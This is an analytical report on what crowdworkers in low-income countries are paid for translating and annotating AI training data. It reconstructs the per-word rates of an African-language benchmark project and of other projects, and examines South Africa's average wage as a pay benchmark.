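# Fair pay for crowdworkers in low-income countries: wage benchmarks and ethics in data annotation and translation

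## What is crowdwork for AI data, and how is it paid?

Crowdwork is work that people do remotely, usually in small pieces, for clients who reach them through an online platform. Much of it now goes into artificial intelligence (AI), because language models and other AI systems are trained and tested on text, images and speech that people have written, translated, labelled or checked. This paid labour is usually called data work, and the person or organisation that commissions and pays for it is the requester. Platforms generally treat the workers as self-employed. Many workers live in low-wage countries, and their currency and cost of living often differ from the requester's. An hourly rate that would be unlawful for an employee in the requester's country may be higher than most wages in the worker's country. This report examines whether such a rate is fair. That depends partly on who does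 the work, how they are paid and what the various wage figures mean.

### Why AI projects hire speakers of a language

Developers can collect billions of words of English text, but they can't do this for most languages. Researchers call a language low-resource when little digital text exists in it. *Bridging the Gap* (Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, 2024) classifies all 2,123 native African languages as low-resource, including the 31 with more than ten million speakers. With so little text, models work worse in these languages, and nobody knows how much worse because the standard tests exist only in English and a few other languages.

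Alhanai and colleagues, at an American company and the Gates Foundation, wanted to measure the gap in eight languages that together have over 160 million speakers: Amharic, Bambara, Igbo, Sepedi, Shona, Sesotho, Setswana and Tsonga. They used two English tests. Winogrande consists of short puzzles in which the reader must work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam, from which they used three medical sections. Machine translation would have been cheaper, but earlier studies had found that it made substantial errors in African languages, and a badly translated question can make a competent model score poorly.

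So they hired people. For Winogrande, a translator put each question into the target language, a validator checked and corrected the translation, and two evaluators rated the result as good, understandable or completely wrong. (This report calls anyone who labels or rates data an annotator, including these evaluators.) Translators and validators could use a machine translation tool as long as they checked and corrected its output by hand. The 3,674 questions in eight languages came to more than 29,000 translated questions, and four people worked on each.

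The evaluators also judged whether a typical native speaker might find each sentence strange, incoherent or disrespectful. They flagged about a fifth of the translated questions, which is unsurprising because the test includes culturally specific situations, such as buying a ticket to a jazz concert. These labels record a speaker's own reaction, so a fluent outsider with a dictionary could not have supplied them.

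Researchers on other languages describe similar needs. Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad (2024), in *Building Better*, surveyed 81 researchers and practitioners who work on more than 70 low-resource languages. Among those who took up this work because of gaps in existing resources, 78% cited scarce data and 58% cited unrepresentative data, such as text that read like a translation. The respondents volunteered, so they may not be typical of everyone who works on these languages.

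### Where requesters find workers

Microtask platforms split a job into units that take seconds or minutes, such as labelling an image or choosing the better of two sentences, and offer them to a large crowd. Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best known. Freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr carry longer and more skilled jobs, and the requester chooses a particular person and agrees terms with them. Outsourcing firms and translation agencies sell the requester a finished product, and they find, manage and pay the workers themselves. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, mapped 283 online work platforms in 2021, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project in Oxford and Berlin that scores platforms on their treatment of workers. Of those platforms, 181 were freelance marketplaces and 46 dealt in microtasks.

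Older papers on crowdwork often discuss Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which no longer exists. Amazon opened it in 2005 and advertised more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, who earned a few cents for a typical task, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon stopped admitting new requesters in the summer of 2026. It closed the site permanently on 30 September, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Demand for the labour continues. The Next Web names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the companies that now recruit people to train models, and adds that the newer firms sell curated workforces and expert annotation rather than tasks at a few cents each.

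Toloka, a microtask platform based in the Netherlands, shows the same shift. It has relaunched its self-service site for requesters and now sorts its workers into general annotators for bulk labelling, trained "AI tutors" who evaluate models, and specialists in fields such as medicine and law.

For a language like Bambara or Tsonga, the availability of speakers often determines how a requester recruits translators. Ousidhoum and colleagues' respondents reported that fluent speakers of low-resource languages are hard or impossible to find on Mechanical Turk and Prolific. To translate Winogrande, Alhanai and colleagues used Upwork, where they could look for the most qualified person available in each language, and paid above South Africa's average wage. For the medical questions they needed translators who knew the subject, so they hired an agency, Translated, which completed the three sections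 in 15 days and charged $11,232.29. The agency decided how much of that went to each translator. This is a general drawback of agencies for requesters who care about pay, because they can't directly see what the translators earn.

Some projects bypass the market and recruit through personal contacts or volunteer communities of speakers. This can build trust, but contributors may go unpaid. More than two thirds of Ousidhoum and colleagues' respondents had at least once gone without proper credit for their work, in money or authorship, and some described being offered company merchandise for months of labour.

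### One payment, from budget to bank account

Suppose a research team has budgeted $90 to have 3,000 words translated. It can offer a piece rate, a price per unit of output, which here would be three cents a word. Or it can offer an hourly contract and pay for the time the translator records.

On Upwork the piece-rate job would normally be a fixed-price contract. Upwork charges the requester at the start and holds the money in escrow, an account that neither side can draw on until the work is done, so the translator can see that the $90 is there before starting. Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work* explains how the money is released. Once the translator submits the work, the requester has 14 days to respond. It can release the money in full or in part, ask for changes, which restarts the 14 days when the translator resubmits, or ask for a refund, which the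 translator has seven days to accept or dispute. If the requester does nothing, Upwork releases the money automatically. Upwork holds approved funds for five more days to guard against fraud, so a translator whose requester never replies waits 19 days.

Upwork deducts a fee of 0% to 15% from the translator's earnings, at a rate it sets in advance for each contract. The rest stays in the translator's account until they withdraw it. Upwork warns that banks and payment vendors may also charge fees.

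On an hourly contract, Upwork logs hours from Monday to Sunday, the requester reviews them the following week, and the money becomes available ten days after the billing week ends. The requester, rather than the translator, bears the risk that the work goes slowly, unlike with a piece rate.

Microtask platforms automate more of the process and give workers less say. Under Toloka's (2025) terms for requesters, a team pays into a prepaid balance, chooses a rate within the platform's suggested hourly range, and launches the project. The platform reserves the money and collects it on delivery, after a language model has checked the output. If a team receives what it specified and then wants something different, it has to open a new project and pay again, which gives workers some protection from clients who change their minds.

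Under its terms for workers, Toloka (2026) aims to review each task within seven days but does not promise to, and it sends the money to a payment processor within 30 days of accepting the work. Toloka or its customer may reject work that misses the specification and is unusable. The worker may then get a chance to redo it without extra pay, or receive part of the fee if part of the work is usable. Workers have seven days to object. Amazon Mechanical Turk worked similarly, but it automatically approved any task that the requester had neither approved nor rejected within 30 days, a safeguard missing from Toloka's terms.

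### What a piece rate is worth per hour

A rate per word tells a worker little until it meets a speed. The basic conversion is

hourly wage = rate per unit × units per hour.

In the invented job above, a translator paid three cents a word who translates 300 words an hour earns $9.00 an hour and finishes in ten hours. If the text is a medical exam and the pace drops to 150 words an hour, the same rate pays $4.50 an hour.

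Both figures count only the hours spent translating. Suppose that at the faster pace the translator also spent an hour writing the bid, an hour reading the guidelines and three hours making corrections after the validator's comments. The job then took 15 hours, and $90 over 15 hours is $6.00 an hour. This is the effective hourly wage, or total pay divided by all hours worked, including unpaid ones. Unpaid hours are easy to overlook because they don't appear on invoices. In a review of 143 papers on digital work, Rahman and Sultana (2025, *Digital Labor*) found that payment by the task leaves out the time workers spend learning tools or waiting for work.

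Take-home pay is what remains after platform fees, transfer and exchange costs, and the worker's expenses. If the platform keeps 10% ($9), withdrawal and currency exchange cost $3, and internet access and electricity cost $6, the translator keeps $72, or $4.80 for each of the 15 hours. A team that reports "$9 an hour" and a translator who reports "under $5" could both be describing this job accurately. A later section examines how large these gaps are in practice.

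To decide whether $9.00 or $4.80 is fair, a requester needs something to hold it against. A wage benchmark is a reference wage that serves this purpose. Four terms come up again and again in the literature, and writers sometimes treat them as interchangeable, which they are not:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| National average wage | The mean earnings of a defined group of employees in a country, often only those in formal jobs |
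| Minimum wage | The lowest pay the law allows for employees in a given place or occupation |
| Living wage | The estimated pay a full-time worker needs for a decent standard of living for a family in a given place |
| Purchasing power parity (PPP) | A conversion between currencies that equalises what money buys, in place of the market exchange rate |

The average wage describes what some people earn, the minimum wage is a legal floor, and the living wage is an estimate of need. These can differ widely within the same city. Purchasing power parity (PPP) converts any of them between countries by adjusting for local prices. Suppose goods that cost $100 in the United States cost the equivalent of $40 in the translator's country at the market exchange rate. An effective wage of $6 there then buys what $15 buys in the United States. A requester who wants to match a $15 American wage could therefore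 defend paying either $6, for equal purchasing power, or $15, for equal dollars.

### How many people do this work, and where

No census counts data workers. The usual figure comes from the World Bank report *Working without Borders* (Datta and Chen, 2023), which estimates that 154 million to 435 million people, or 4.4% to 12.5% of the world's labour force, do online gig work of all kinds, including design and programming.

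The range is wide because the two figures come from different methods. For the low figure, the World Bank team scraped platforms' websites and combined the results with web traffic data to estimate the number of distinct registered workers. That estimate leaves out China, and Datta and Chen think it may be too low. For the high figure, they surveyed internet users in 17 countries and included anyone who did gig work on the side. Only 132.5 million of the 435 million were "main" gig workers. The slides for the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* define a main worker as someone who either works 20 hours a week or more and earns over a quarter of their income this way, or works 10 to 19 hours and earns over half. "Marginal" workers work less than ten hours a week and earn less than a quarter of their income this way. The 435 million therefore includes many people who do not live off online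 work. The share who do data work is unknown.

According to Fairwork, most clients are in the Global North, the vast majority of available workers are in the Global South, and a few mostly American companies control the platforms. The African translation project fits this pattern, as its funds and researchers are in the United States. The World Bank's evidence suggests a less lopsided market. Datta and Chen attribute 40% of visits to gig platforms to low- and middle-income countries, with India, the Philippines, Pakistan and Nigeria among the largest sources in that group. Visits include both clients and workers, so this figure doesn't measure the workforce alone. They also found that demand was rising faster in developing countries. Almost 60% of the firms they surveyed in low- and lower-middle-income countries had increased the share of work they gave to gig workers, compared with less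 than half of firms in richer countries.

### Why the minimum wage seldom applies

Minimum-wage laws generally protect employees but not self-employed people, who can usually legally agree to sell their services at a low price. Platforms write their contracts to reflect this distinction. Workers who sign up with Toloka, for example, declare that they are independent contractors who "bear the financial risk" of their services. They pay for their own equipment, have no claim to sick leave or overtime, and are not guaranteed a minimum income. In return, they may turn down any task and work for competitors, and the company promises not to set their hours.

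Platforms argue that workers are not employees because they are free to decline tasks. Some workers do value that freedom, especially those who cannot leave home or who fit the work around another job, but it is worth less to people who have no other work available. Amazon and its defenders argued for years that Mechanical Turk was never meant to be a full-time job and that people chose to accept the pay. Kauffman (2026) rejects this from experience in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. Kauffman turned to the platform in 2015, when illness made it necessary to work from home, depended on it full time, and writes of having had "no meaningful choice".

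In poorer countries, an employment contract would not guarantee legal protection either. Datta and Chen note that over 90% of workers in low-income countries are in the informal sector, outside labour regulation, and that 75% of the gig workers they surveyed in Nigeria had no pension plan. An online translator there who lacks a legal minimum wage is in the same position as most other workers.

A platform can still set its own pay floor. In its 2025 ratings, Fairwork looked for evidence that most workers on a platform earn at least their local minimum wage, and found it for four of 16 platforms: ComeUp, Elharefa, Terawork and Translated, the agency that handled the medical questions. It did not find enough evidence for Upwork, Fiverr, Clickworker and Mechanical Turk, which could be because of missing documents or low pay. WageIndicator, a foundation that collects wage data, has proposed a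 "living tariff", a pay floor for the self-employed that follows the cost of living. In *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide*, WageIndicator's director Dragstra (2026) welcomed the convention on platform work that the ILO adopted in June 2026. Until countries turn it into national law, the rate for a translated sentence in Sepedi or Shona depends on what the requester budgets and what a translator will accept.

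## How do research teams set the pay of translators, validators and annotators?

Alhanai and colleagues paid translators $0.0237 a word for Sepedi, Shona and six other languages. The arithmetic behind this rate suggests that they derived it from a wage rather than a market price. Other research teams often do the same, choosing a wage benchmark, estimating how long one unit of work takes, and calculating a piece rate from the two. If the estimate is too short, workers earn less than the benchmark, and the team may never notice because it pays by the unit and doesn't see how many hours they work.

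### Whom the African translation project hired

The team recruited 23 translators, 28 validators and 48 evaluators on Upwork. It ranked candidates by how well they said they knew English and the target language, whether they had a "Top Rated" badge, their job success score, their past earnings on the platform, and any earlier translation jobs in the language. The last four criteria favour people who have a record on Upwork.

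The team offered the same price per word in every language, even where translators were scarce. Its search found fewer than 100 translators each for Sesotho, Shona, Setswana, Bambara, Sepedi and Tsonga. In some cases it could not find anyone with experience, and it had little control over which dialect the translators spoke.

Alhanai and colleagues published a profile of each of their 65 workers, with initials, country and Upwork record. Many did more than one job. Nine translators also worked as validators, though never on their own translations. Forty-eight of the workers lived in South Africa, five in Zimbabwe, four in Ethiopia, three in Nigeria, two in Mali, and one each in Botswana, Malawi and Senegal. A few had never had a job on Upwork, while the Bambara translator in Mali had logged more than 13,000 hours.

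Of the 23 translators, 11 worked on the eight new languages. The other 12 worked only on Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu, for which the paper uses translations from an earlier Gates Foundation dataset. Five of the 11 lived outside South Africa, whose average wage was the benchmark for everyone's pay. The profiles list one translator each for Amharic, Bambara, Sesotho and Shona, so each of those four must have translated the whole set alone.

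### How 2.37 cents a word becomes $8.75 an hour

Each language had 73,742 words to translate. A translator could take anything from 20% to 100% of them and had up to five days. Alhanai and colleagues state that the price then works out at a minimum of $8.75 an hour, against an average wage in South Africa of $7.30. They report how many days the work took, but not how many hours. A reconstruction comes within a cent of their figure:

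- 20% of 73,742 words is 14,748 words.
- 14,748 words at $0.0237 come to $349.53.
- Five days of eight hours make 40 hours.
- $349.53 over 40 hours is $8.74 an hour.

The team probably decided to pay $350 for a fifth of the questions, a week's work, and calculated the price per word from that. Dividing $350 by 14,748 words gives $0.0237 after rounding. That rounding would explain why the hourly rate is a cent short of $8.75, the exact rate for $350 over 40 hours.

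The 40 hours are an assumption, not a measurement. They imply a pace of 369 words an hour, including the time spent reading the instructions and checking that both answer options fit grammatically into the gap in the sentence. Anyone who translated fewer than 308 words an hour earned less than the $7.30 benchmark. A translator working at 300 words an hour, the pace in the previous section's invented example, would earn $7.11 an hour, and one working at 150 words would earn $3.56. The $8.75 is the hourly pay of a translator who took the smallest share of the work and spread it over all five days, and it is a minimum only if nobody worked more than eight hours a day.

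Fast translators could earn far more. The Sesotho translation took nine days, longer than any other language, and its one translator earned about $1,748 at the published price. Assuming eight-hour days, that is about $24 an hour. It also requires translating more than 1,000 words an hour, which is hard to do without relying heavily on machine translation.

The team allowed machine translation but checked for overuse. The translation form compared each answer with Google Translate's version and displayed a warning when the two were nearly identical. In the finished translations, at most 22% of the questions in any language were that close to Google Translate's version. Such a check matters under a piece rate because translators earn the same per word whether they write the translation or accept the machine's. It protects the requester but doesn't measure how long translators worked.

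The totals don't quite match the price either. At $0.0237 per word, the 589,936 words in eight languages would cost $13,981, but the project's translation bill was $15,126.40, about $1,145 more. Platform charges to the requester, bonuses or repeated work could each explain the difference, though money spent on platform charges would not have reached the translators.

### What validators and evaluators earned

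For the other two roles, Alhanai and colleagues report total pay of $9,179.37 for validators and $4,680.72 for evaluators, and state that everyone earned more than $7.30 an hour. Dividing the totals by the amount of work shows how fast people had to work for that to be true.

Validation cost an average of 31 cents for each of the 29,392 translated questions. At that rate, a validator had to check 23 questions an hour, or one every two and a half minutes, to earn $7.30. That is enough time to approve a good translation but not much to rewrite a bad one. Validators changed 4.9% of the questions in Sesotho and 65.3% in Shona. If they earned the same per question in both languages, the Shona validators did many times more writing for the same pay. Validation took nine days in Shona, the longest of any language, and four in Setswana. Anyone who agrees to a fixed price for checking a text before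 seeing it risks doing more work than expected for the same pay.

Corrections are an imperfect measure of quality, because a low share could mean either that the Sesotho translator did well or that the validator was lenient.

Two evaluators rated each question in all eight languages, which makes 16 full sets. The cost comes to $292.55 per set, or 8 cents a question. At $7.30 an hour, $292.55 buys almost exactly 40 hours, so the team seems to have budgeted another five-day week. In that week an evaluator had to read 3,674 English questions with their translations and judge each one for quality and cultural fit, which allows 39 seconds per question.

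The evaluators' ratings were not very consistent. Their agreement on quality was highest in Shona, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed even less on cultural strangeness. Alhanai and colleagues suggest that different people are sensitive to different things, and they note that kappa is unreliable when nearly all answers fall into one category. Haste might also have reduced agreement, but nobody can tell without recorded hours.

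### Why the agency's price says little about pay

The agency Translated charged $11,232.29 to translate three medical sections into eight languages, or about 5.2 cents a word at 27,107 words per language. If the bill also covered the one section that the team had translated into Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu, the price was 4.8 cents a word.

That is twice what the Upwork translators received, but it includes the agency's margin, management and any checking it did. The comparable Upwork figure covers the translator, validator and two evaluators, who together cost $28,986.49, or 4.9 cents a word, so the two routes cost the research team almost the same. The team knew the price it had offered each Upwork translator. For the medical questions, it had a guarantee that the translators had experience in the subject, but no figure for their pay.

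The agency's higher price did not always buy text that differed much from machine translation. In Bambara, 79% of the agency's output was nearly identical to Google Translate's, by the same overlap measure the team used for the Upwork translations. Part of this overlap may be because people and machines naturally translate medical terms and short answer options the same way. Still, anyone paying an agency's rate in the belief that the money goes to a human translator has reason to ask how the text was produced.

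Alhanai and colleagues describe human translation as the most expensive part of extending their work to more languages. To save money, they suggest that future projects automatically flag doubtful translations and have people check only those. Validators and evaluators received 48% of the money spent on Upwork, so most of the saving would come from paying them for less work.

### The rules that other teams follow

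Eight papers from 2025 and 2026 disclose something about how they set pay, and between them they follow seven different rules.

*Multilingual Coreference Resolution via Cycle-Consistent Machine Translation* (2026) also uses a national average wage as its benchmark. One annotator with a master's degree corrected Romanian translations and earned 84% more than Romania's average wage, compared with the African project's stated minimum of 20% above South Africa's average.

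Two teams based their pay on the national minimum wage. For *AfriVoices-KE*, Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 hours of speech in Dholuo, Kalenjin, Kikuyu, Maasai and Somali from more than 4,600 people in Kenya, and set all their rates above the Kenyan minimum wage. For *CrossNews-UA*, Dementieva, Sukhodolskaya and Fraser (2025) asked workers on Toloka to judge whether two news articles, at least one of them in Ukrainian, described the same events. They aligned the pay with Ukraine's minimum wage, which was then $1.12 an hour.

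Two other projects used professional pay as a benchmark. Qualified physicians wrote reference answers and rated answers for *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, and the researchers compared the physicians' earnings with the starting salary of a government doctor in Bangladesh. The linguists who judged translations for *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) received "standard commercial translation rates for their region".

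For *GENDIS* (2026), Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, from the World Bank and four universities, hired nine people in India, Kenya and Nigeria to label whether and how YouTube comments mention gender. The team paid institutional rates for short-term consultants, which depend on the country and the consultant's level, so it did not need to choose a benchmark.

For *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026), university students corrected machine translations of image captions into nine languages, including Hindi, Vietnamese and Azerbaijani. Their hourly pay was based on wages in the country where they worked, rather than wages where those languages are spoken.

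*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which collects exam questions from native speakers of many languages, has its own price list in dollars. Contributors can take the money or become co-authors of the paper.

The table lists published pay in its original units. The last column gives the hourly equivalent, with reconstructed values marked "est."

| Project | Rule | Published pay | Per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
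| Alhanai and colleagues, translators | Above South Africa's average wage, $7.30 an hour | $0.0237 a word | $8.75 or more, by the team's reckoning |
| *Multilingual Coreference Resolution via Cycle-Consistent Machine Translation* | Above Romania's average wage, €13.60 an hour | €25 an hour | €25 |
| Wanzare and colleagues | Above Kenya's minimum wage | $16 per validated hour of speech; $0.08 per translated sentence | $5.50 to $9 for recording (est.) |
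| Dementieva and colleagues | Ukraine's minimum wage, $1.12 an hour | $0.26 per pair of articles | $1.72 if accepted (est.) |
| *BanTMedQA* | Starting pay of a government doctor, 346 taka an hour | 20 taka per answer written; 5 taka per rating | 400 to 600 taka for writing; 300 taka for rating |
| *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* | Regional commercial rates | No sum | No sum; experts earned twice as much as the others |
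| Koch and colleagues | Institutional rates by country and level | $4.40 a day in India; $10.47 to $13.92 in Kenya; $8.60 in Nigeria | India $0.55; Kenya $1.31 to $1.74; Nigeria $1.08 (est.) |
| *MultiInpaintCOCO* | Wages in the country of work | 223% of the minimum wage and 125% of the median wage | As published |
| *INCLUDE-2.0* | Own price list, or co-authorship | $0.50 to $0.70 per question | Depends on speed |

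None of the hourly figures allows for platform fees or for unpaid time such as writing a bid, which a later section takes up.

### Minimum-wage rules in Ukraine and Kenya

Dementieva's team reported that the average task took 9.06 minutes, so its pay of $0.26 a task comes to $1.72 an hour, about 50% more than Ukraine's minimum wage. The team paid this rate only for accepted work. Three people judged each pair of articles, and a worker outvoted by the other two could have the task rejected. The team still paid $0.15 for a rejected task if the worker had written a sensible explanation. At the average speed, that comes to $0.99 an hour, which is below the minimum wage.

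Rejections seem to have been common. Dividing each line of the published budget by the price per task suggests about 1,250 accepted tasks and nearly 870 rejected ones that still earned the $0.15. The average payment would then be about $0.22, or $1.44 an hour. These figures are approximate because the budget lines don't add up to the printed total. The initial training was unpaid, and the entrance exam paid $0.20 for each accepted task.

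Dementieva and colleagues explain the rate as a balance between fair wages and a limited grant. The whole job cost $464.16, so doubling every payment would have added another $464. The grant therefore looks like a weak reason here, though it would be a stronger one for a dataset a hundred times the size. The workers seem to have been content. They gave the main project 4.98 out of 5 in a rating that covered pay, task design and the organisers' responsiveness. But the raters had already chosen to take the job, and they were probably comparing it with other tasks on Toloka rather than with a salary. The median worker completed 52 tasks, which is nearly eight hours' work for at most $13.52.

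In Kenya, contributors who read sentences into a phone app or talked about a picture earned 2,000 shillings ($16) for each hour of speech that passed review. In pilot trials, Wanzare and colleagues found that an hour of raw audio held about 350 sentences, while an hour of validated speech needed 800 to 1,000. A reader would therefore have to record for 2.3 to 2.9 hours to earn the $16, which is about $5.50 to $7 an hour. In the finished dataset the average sentence lasted six seconds, so 600 would have filled an hour, and the pay would have been closer to $9 an hour. These estimates leave out the time spent choosing each sentence, passing the app's noise check and listening to the recording.

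Reviewers rejected 1.5% to 5% of the recordings of read sentences and 6% to 17% of the unscripted speech, mostly for poor sound or background noise, so contributors with noisy homes or cheap phones risked earning less for their work. Many also expected cash as soon as they finished recording, and the team reports that doubts about the payment schedule made it harder to win people's trust.

Translators on the same Kenyan project received 8 cents a sentence. The African translation project paid 48 cents for a Winogrande question of about 20 words. The Kenyan sentences were shorter, so the gap in pay per word is less than six to one, but it is still large. The Gates Foundation funded both projects, so a difference in sponsors' wealth does not explain the gap. Wanzare and colleagues state that every role paid more than the minimum wage. Readers can't check this for translators because the paper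 gives neither the minimum wage in shillings nor the number of sentences a translator finished in an hour.

The transcribers' rate of 5,000 shillings ($38) an hour raises a similar problem. It was excellent pay if it covered an hour of work, but the true wage was several times lower if it covered an hour of audio, because typing out every word and marking each pause and change of language takes much longer than the recording lasts.

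### Salary scales and price lists

The physicians in Bangladesh earned 20 taka for each answer they wrote and 5 taka for each rating. The researchers estimated that this came to 400 to 600 taka an hour for writing and about 300 for rating. Their benchmark was 346 taka an hour, based on monthly pay of about 60,000 taka, including allowances, and a 40-hour week. Rating alone paid less than this, but the same physicians did both jobs and averaged between 360 and 450 taka an hour, 4% to 30% above the benchmark. The benchmark is fairly demanding because it uses a 2026 pay scale that the government had not yet fully introduced. It is also sensible because it reflects what these physicians could earn in a regular job. A national average or minimum wage would have been a much lower benchmark.

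The lowest rates in the table come from Koch and colleagues. Their annotators each labelled 3,200 comments in 10 to 12 hours, or one every 11 to 14 seconds. Assuming an eight-hour day, the daily rate for India works out to 55 cents an hour, or $5.50 to $6.60 for the whole job and about a fifth of a cent per comment. Some comments contained misogyny, transphobia or references to violence, and the task carried a content warning. Annotators in Kenya earned 2.4 to 3.2 times as much per day as those in India for the same task. Part of the difference may reflect seniority, because the Indian annotators were all students and the Kenyans had finished their degrees.

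An institutional scale is quick to apply and easy to defend to an auditor, and it removes any suspicion that the researchers bargained people down. But it was not designed for this kind of work, and a team that follows it can end up paying less than it would have chosen. Koch and colleagues at least made the result visible by publishing the sums.

*INCLUDE-2.0* pays more per question to contributors who deliver more, up to a limit. The price is $0.50 per question for those who deliver 300 to 500, and it rises in steps to $0.70 for those who deliver more than 1,200. There are small bonuses for exams that someone has to prepare by hand and for covering a wider range of subjects. Beyond 2,000 questions, contributors earn only $50 for each further thousand, or five cents a question. Someone who delivers 2,000 questions earns $1,400 before bonuses, and someone who delivers 3,000 earns $1,450.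 A limit may be sensible if the aim is variety, but contributors should know about it before they start.

Co-authorship offered instead of pay suits a doctoral student much better than a schoolteacher, who does not benefit from being listed on a publication. It does address the complaint about missing credit that Ousidhoum and colleagues heard from researchers working on low-resource languages, but teams could also address it by both paying contributors and naming them.

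### How much a reader can check

A stated hourly wage depends on a time estimate, and teams make that estimate in different ways. The *CrossNews-UA* team reported the average time its workers took. The African project appears to have assumed a working week. For *MultiInpaintCOCO*, the researchers told the students that the job should take six hours and later asked how long it had taken. They admit that giving this estimate biased the answers. Hourly contracts reduce the problem only if workers feel free to report their real hours, which may be difficult for students whom a researcher has recruited in class.

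The most useful disclosures give the price per unit, the time per unit and the benchmark. *CrossNews-UA* and *BanTMedQA* report all three, so readers can see exactly where their pay falls below the target. A phrase such as "standard commercial translation rates" may describe generous pay, but workers and reviewers can't check it. Koch and colleagues argue that pay is central to the ethics of annotation and that researchers should therefore report rates rather than only state that they paid people. All nine projects described here reported something about pay, so readers can't infer from them how often projects across the field report nothing.

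Where a team reports its workers' pay also matters. The African translation project's ethical statement describes what the new benchmarks will do for speakers of neglected languages but does not mention the translators. Their pay appears in the methods and in a technical appendix, followed by 65 profiles that give initials, country, past earnings and job success scores. Some of the languages had only a handful of translators on Upwork, so a former client could probably recognise several of the people profiled. Koch and colleagues, whose panels had three people each, reported annotators' ages, education and gender only for each country's team as a whole, to make individuals harder to identify, but still gave the daily rates in full.

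## How good a yardstick is the national average wage?

Alhanai and colleagues gave their price per word to four decimal places but said little about the wage they compared it with. They described $7.30 an hour as the average wage in South Africa, citing a report by the national statistics office, Statistics South Africa (Stats SA). Most South African workers earn well below that. The figure was also several years out of date when the team used it, and more than half of the people who worked on the eight new languages lived in other countries.

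### Where the $7.30 comes from

The paper doesn't show how the team arrived at $7.30. Its source, Stats SA's *Labour Market Dynamics in South Africa, 2020* (2020), gives monthly earnings in rand, so someone had to choose a monthly figure, divide it by a number of hours and convert the result into dollars.

The Stats SA report contains two sets of earnings. The first comes from a survey of households and gives a median of R4,000 a month for employees. That is about $1.40 an hour, which is far too low to be the source of the $7.30 figure. The second comes from a survey of employers and gives mean earnings of R22,395 in February 2020, R21,448 in May, R22,588 in August and R23,119 in November. The $7.30 almost certainly comes from this second set.

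The hours and the exchange rate are harder to determine. Stats SA treats 40 to 45 hours a week as normal for a full-time job, which is 173 to 195 hours a month. Some people use 160 hours (40 hours times four weeks), which overstates hourly pay because most months are longer than four weeks. The rand averaged about 16.5 to the dollar in 2020 and about 18.3 in 2024. The table converts the lowest and highest monthly figures for 2020 to hourly pay under each assumption.

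| Monthly earnings | Hours a month | Rand an hour | Dollars at 16.5 (2020) | Dollars at 18.3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R21,448 (May) | 160 | R134.05 | $8.12 | $7.33 |
| R21,448 (May) | 173.3 | R123.74 | $7.50 | $6.76 |
| R21,448 (May) | 195 | R109.99 | $6.67 | $6.01 |
| R23,119 (November) | 160 | R144.49 | $8.76 | $7.90 |
| R23,119 (November) | 173.3 | R133.38 | $8.08 | $7.29 |
| R23,119 (November) | 195 | R118.56 | $7.19 | $6.48 |

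Only two of the results are within five cents of $7.30, and both use the 2024 exchange rate, so the team probably converted 2020 wages into dollars at the 2024 rate. Other calculations are possible. For example, the mean for all four quarters of 2020, converted at the 2020 rate, also gives $7.30 if the working week is 43 hours, though 43 would be an unusual choice.

The rand lost about a tenth of its dollar value between 2020 and 2024, while wages in rand rose. Converting a 2020 wage at the 2024 exchange rate lowers the benchmark because it includes the currency's fall but not the pay rises.

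Depending on the assumptions used, the same Stats SA report can yield any hourly figure from $6.01 to $8.76. The team's stated minimum for translators, $8.75, is 46% above the bottom of that range and a cent below the top.

### Whose wages the average describes

Stats SA's mean comes from the payrolls of businesses and government bodies. According to Stats SA's *Quarterly employment statistics (QES), June 2020* (2020), the sample covers about 20,000 employers outside agriculture that are registered for value added tax. They employed 9.5 million people in June 2020. The household survey counted 15.1 million people in work on average that year, so the mean covers fewer than two thirds of workers.

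The missing third includes farm workers, domestic workers, people in unregistered businesses and most of the self-employed, and these groups tend to earn less. Domestic workers earned a median of R2,200 a month in 2020, according to Stats SA's *Monthly earnings in South Africa, 2017-2022* (2024). In 2022 self-employed people without employees earned a median of R3,500, compared with R5,417 for employees. The mean also leaves out the 6.3 million unemployed people who were looking for work.

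South Africans who translate on Upwork are self-employed, so the benchmark excludes the kind of worker the team was hiring. A freelancer can reasonably ask to earn as much as an employee, so the comparison isn't wrong. But a claim to pay "above the average wage" sounds as if it covers all workers, when the average here covers only people with formal jobs.

Some details of the employer survey also affect the conversion to an hourly rate. Stats SA includes bonuses and overtime, which made up about 7% of all pay in the June 2020 quarter. This raises the hourly figure, because dividing by a standard week ignores the extra hours. About one employee in ten was part-time, which lowers the figure, because the calculation divides their monthly pay by full-time hours.

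The choice of year also caused a distortion. Between March and June 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown, formal employers shed 648,000 jobs, including 192,000 in trade, the industry with the lowest average pay. When low-paid people lose their jobs, mean pay goes up even if nobody gets a rise. Mean pay in November 2020 was 3% higher than in February, although there were over half a million fewer employees. Stats SA warns that changes in the make-up of the workforce can move the average in this way.

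### Mean and median in a very unequal country

The mean is total pay divided by the number of employees, and the median is the pay of the middle earner. If nine people earn R5,000 a month and one earns R170,000, their median pay is R5,000 and their mean pay is R21,500, which is far from what any of them earns.

South Africa's mean wage is also far above its median. The mean for the four quarters of 2020 was about R22,400 a month, more than five times the median of R4,000 in the same report. Stats SA later changed how it fills in missing data in the household survey and raised the 2020 median to R5,200, but the mean is still more than four times as high. Inequality explains only part of the gap, because the mean covers only formal jobs and the median covers all employees. The mean also comes from payrolls, while the median relies on what household members report, sometimes on each other's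 behalf.

Even so, most South Africans clearly earn less than the mean. In the 2020 report, nine out of ten employees earned less than R19,500 a month. In the revised figures, which are higher, a quarter of employees earned more than R15,000 in 2022 and a tenth earned more than R26,500. By either set of figures, a wage of R22,400 is in the top quarter and possibly the top tenth. Pay also differs widely between population groups. In 2022 the median white employee earned R21,000 a month and the median black African employee R4,684, according to Stats SA.

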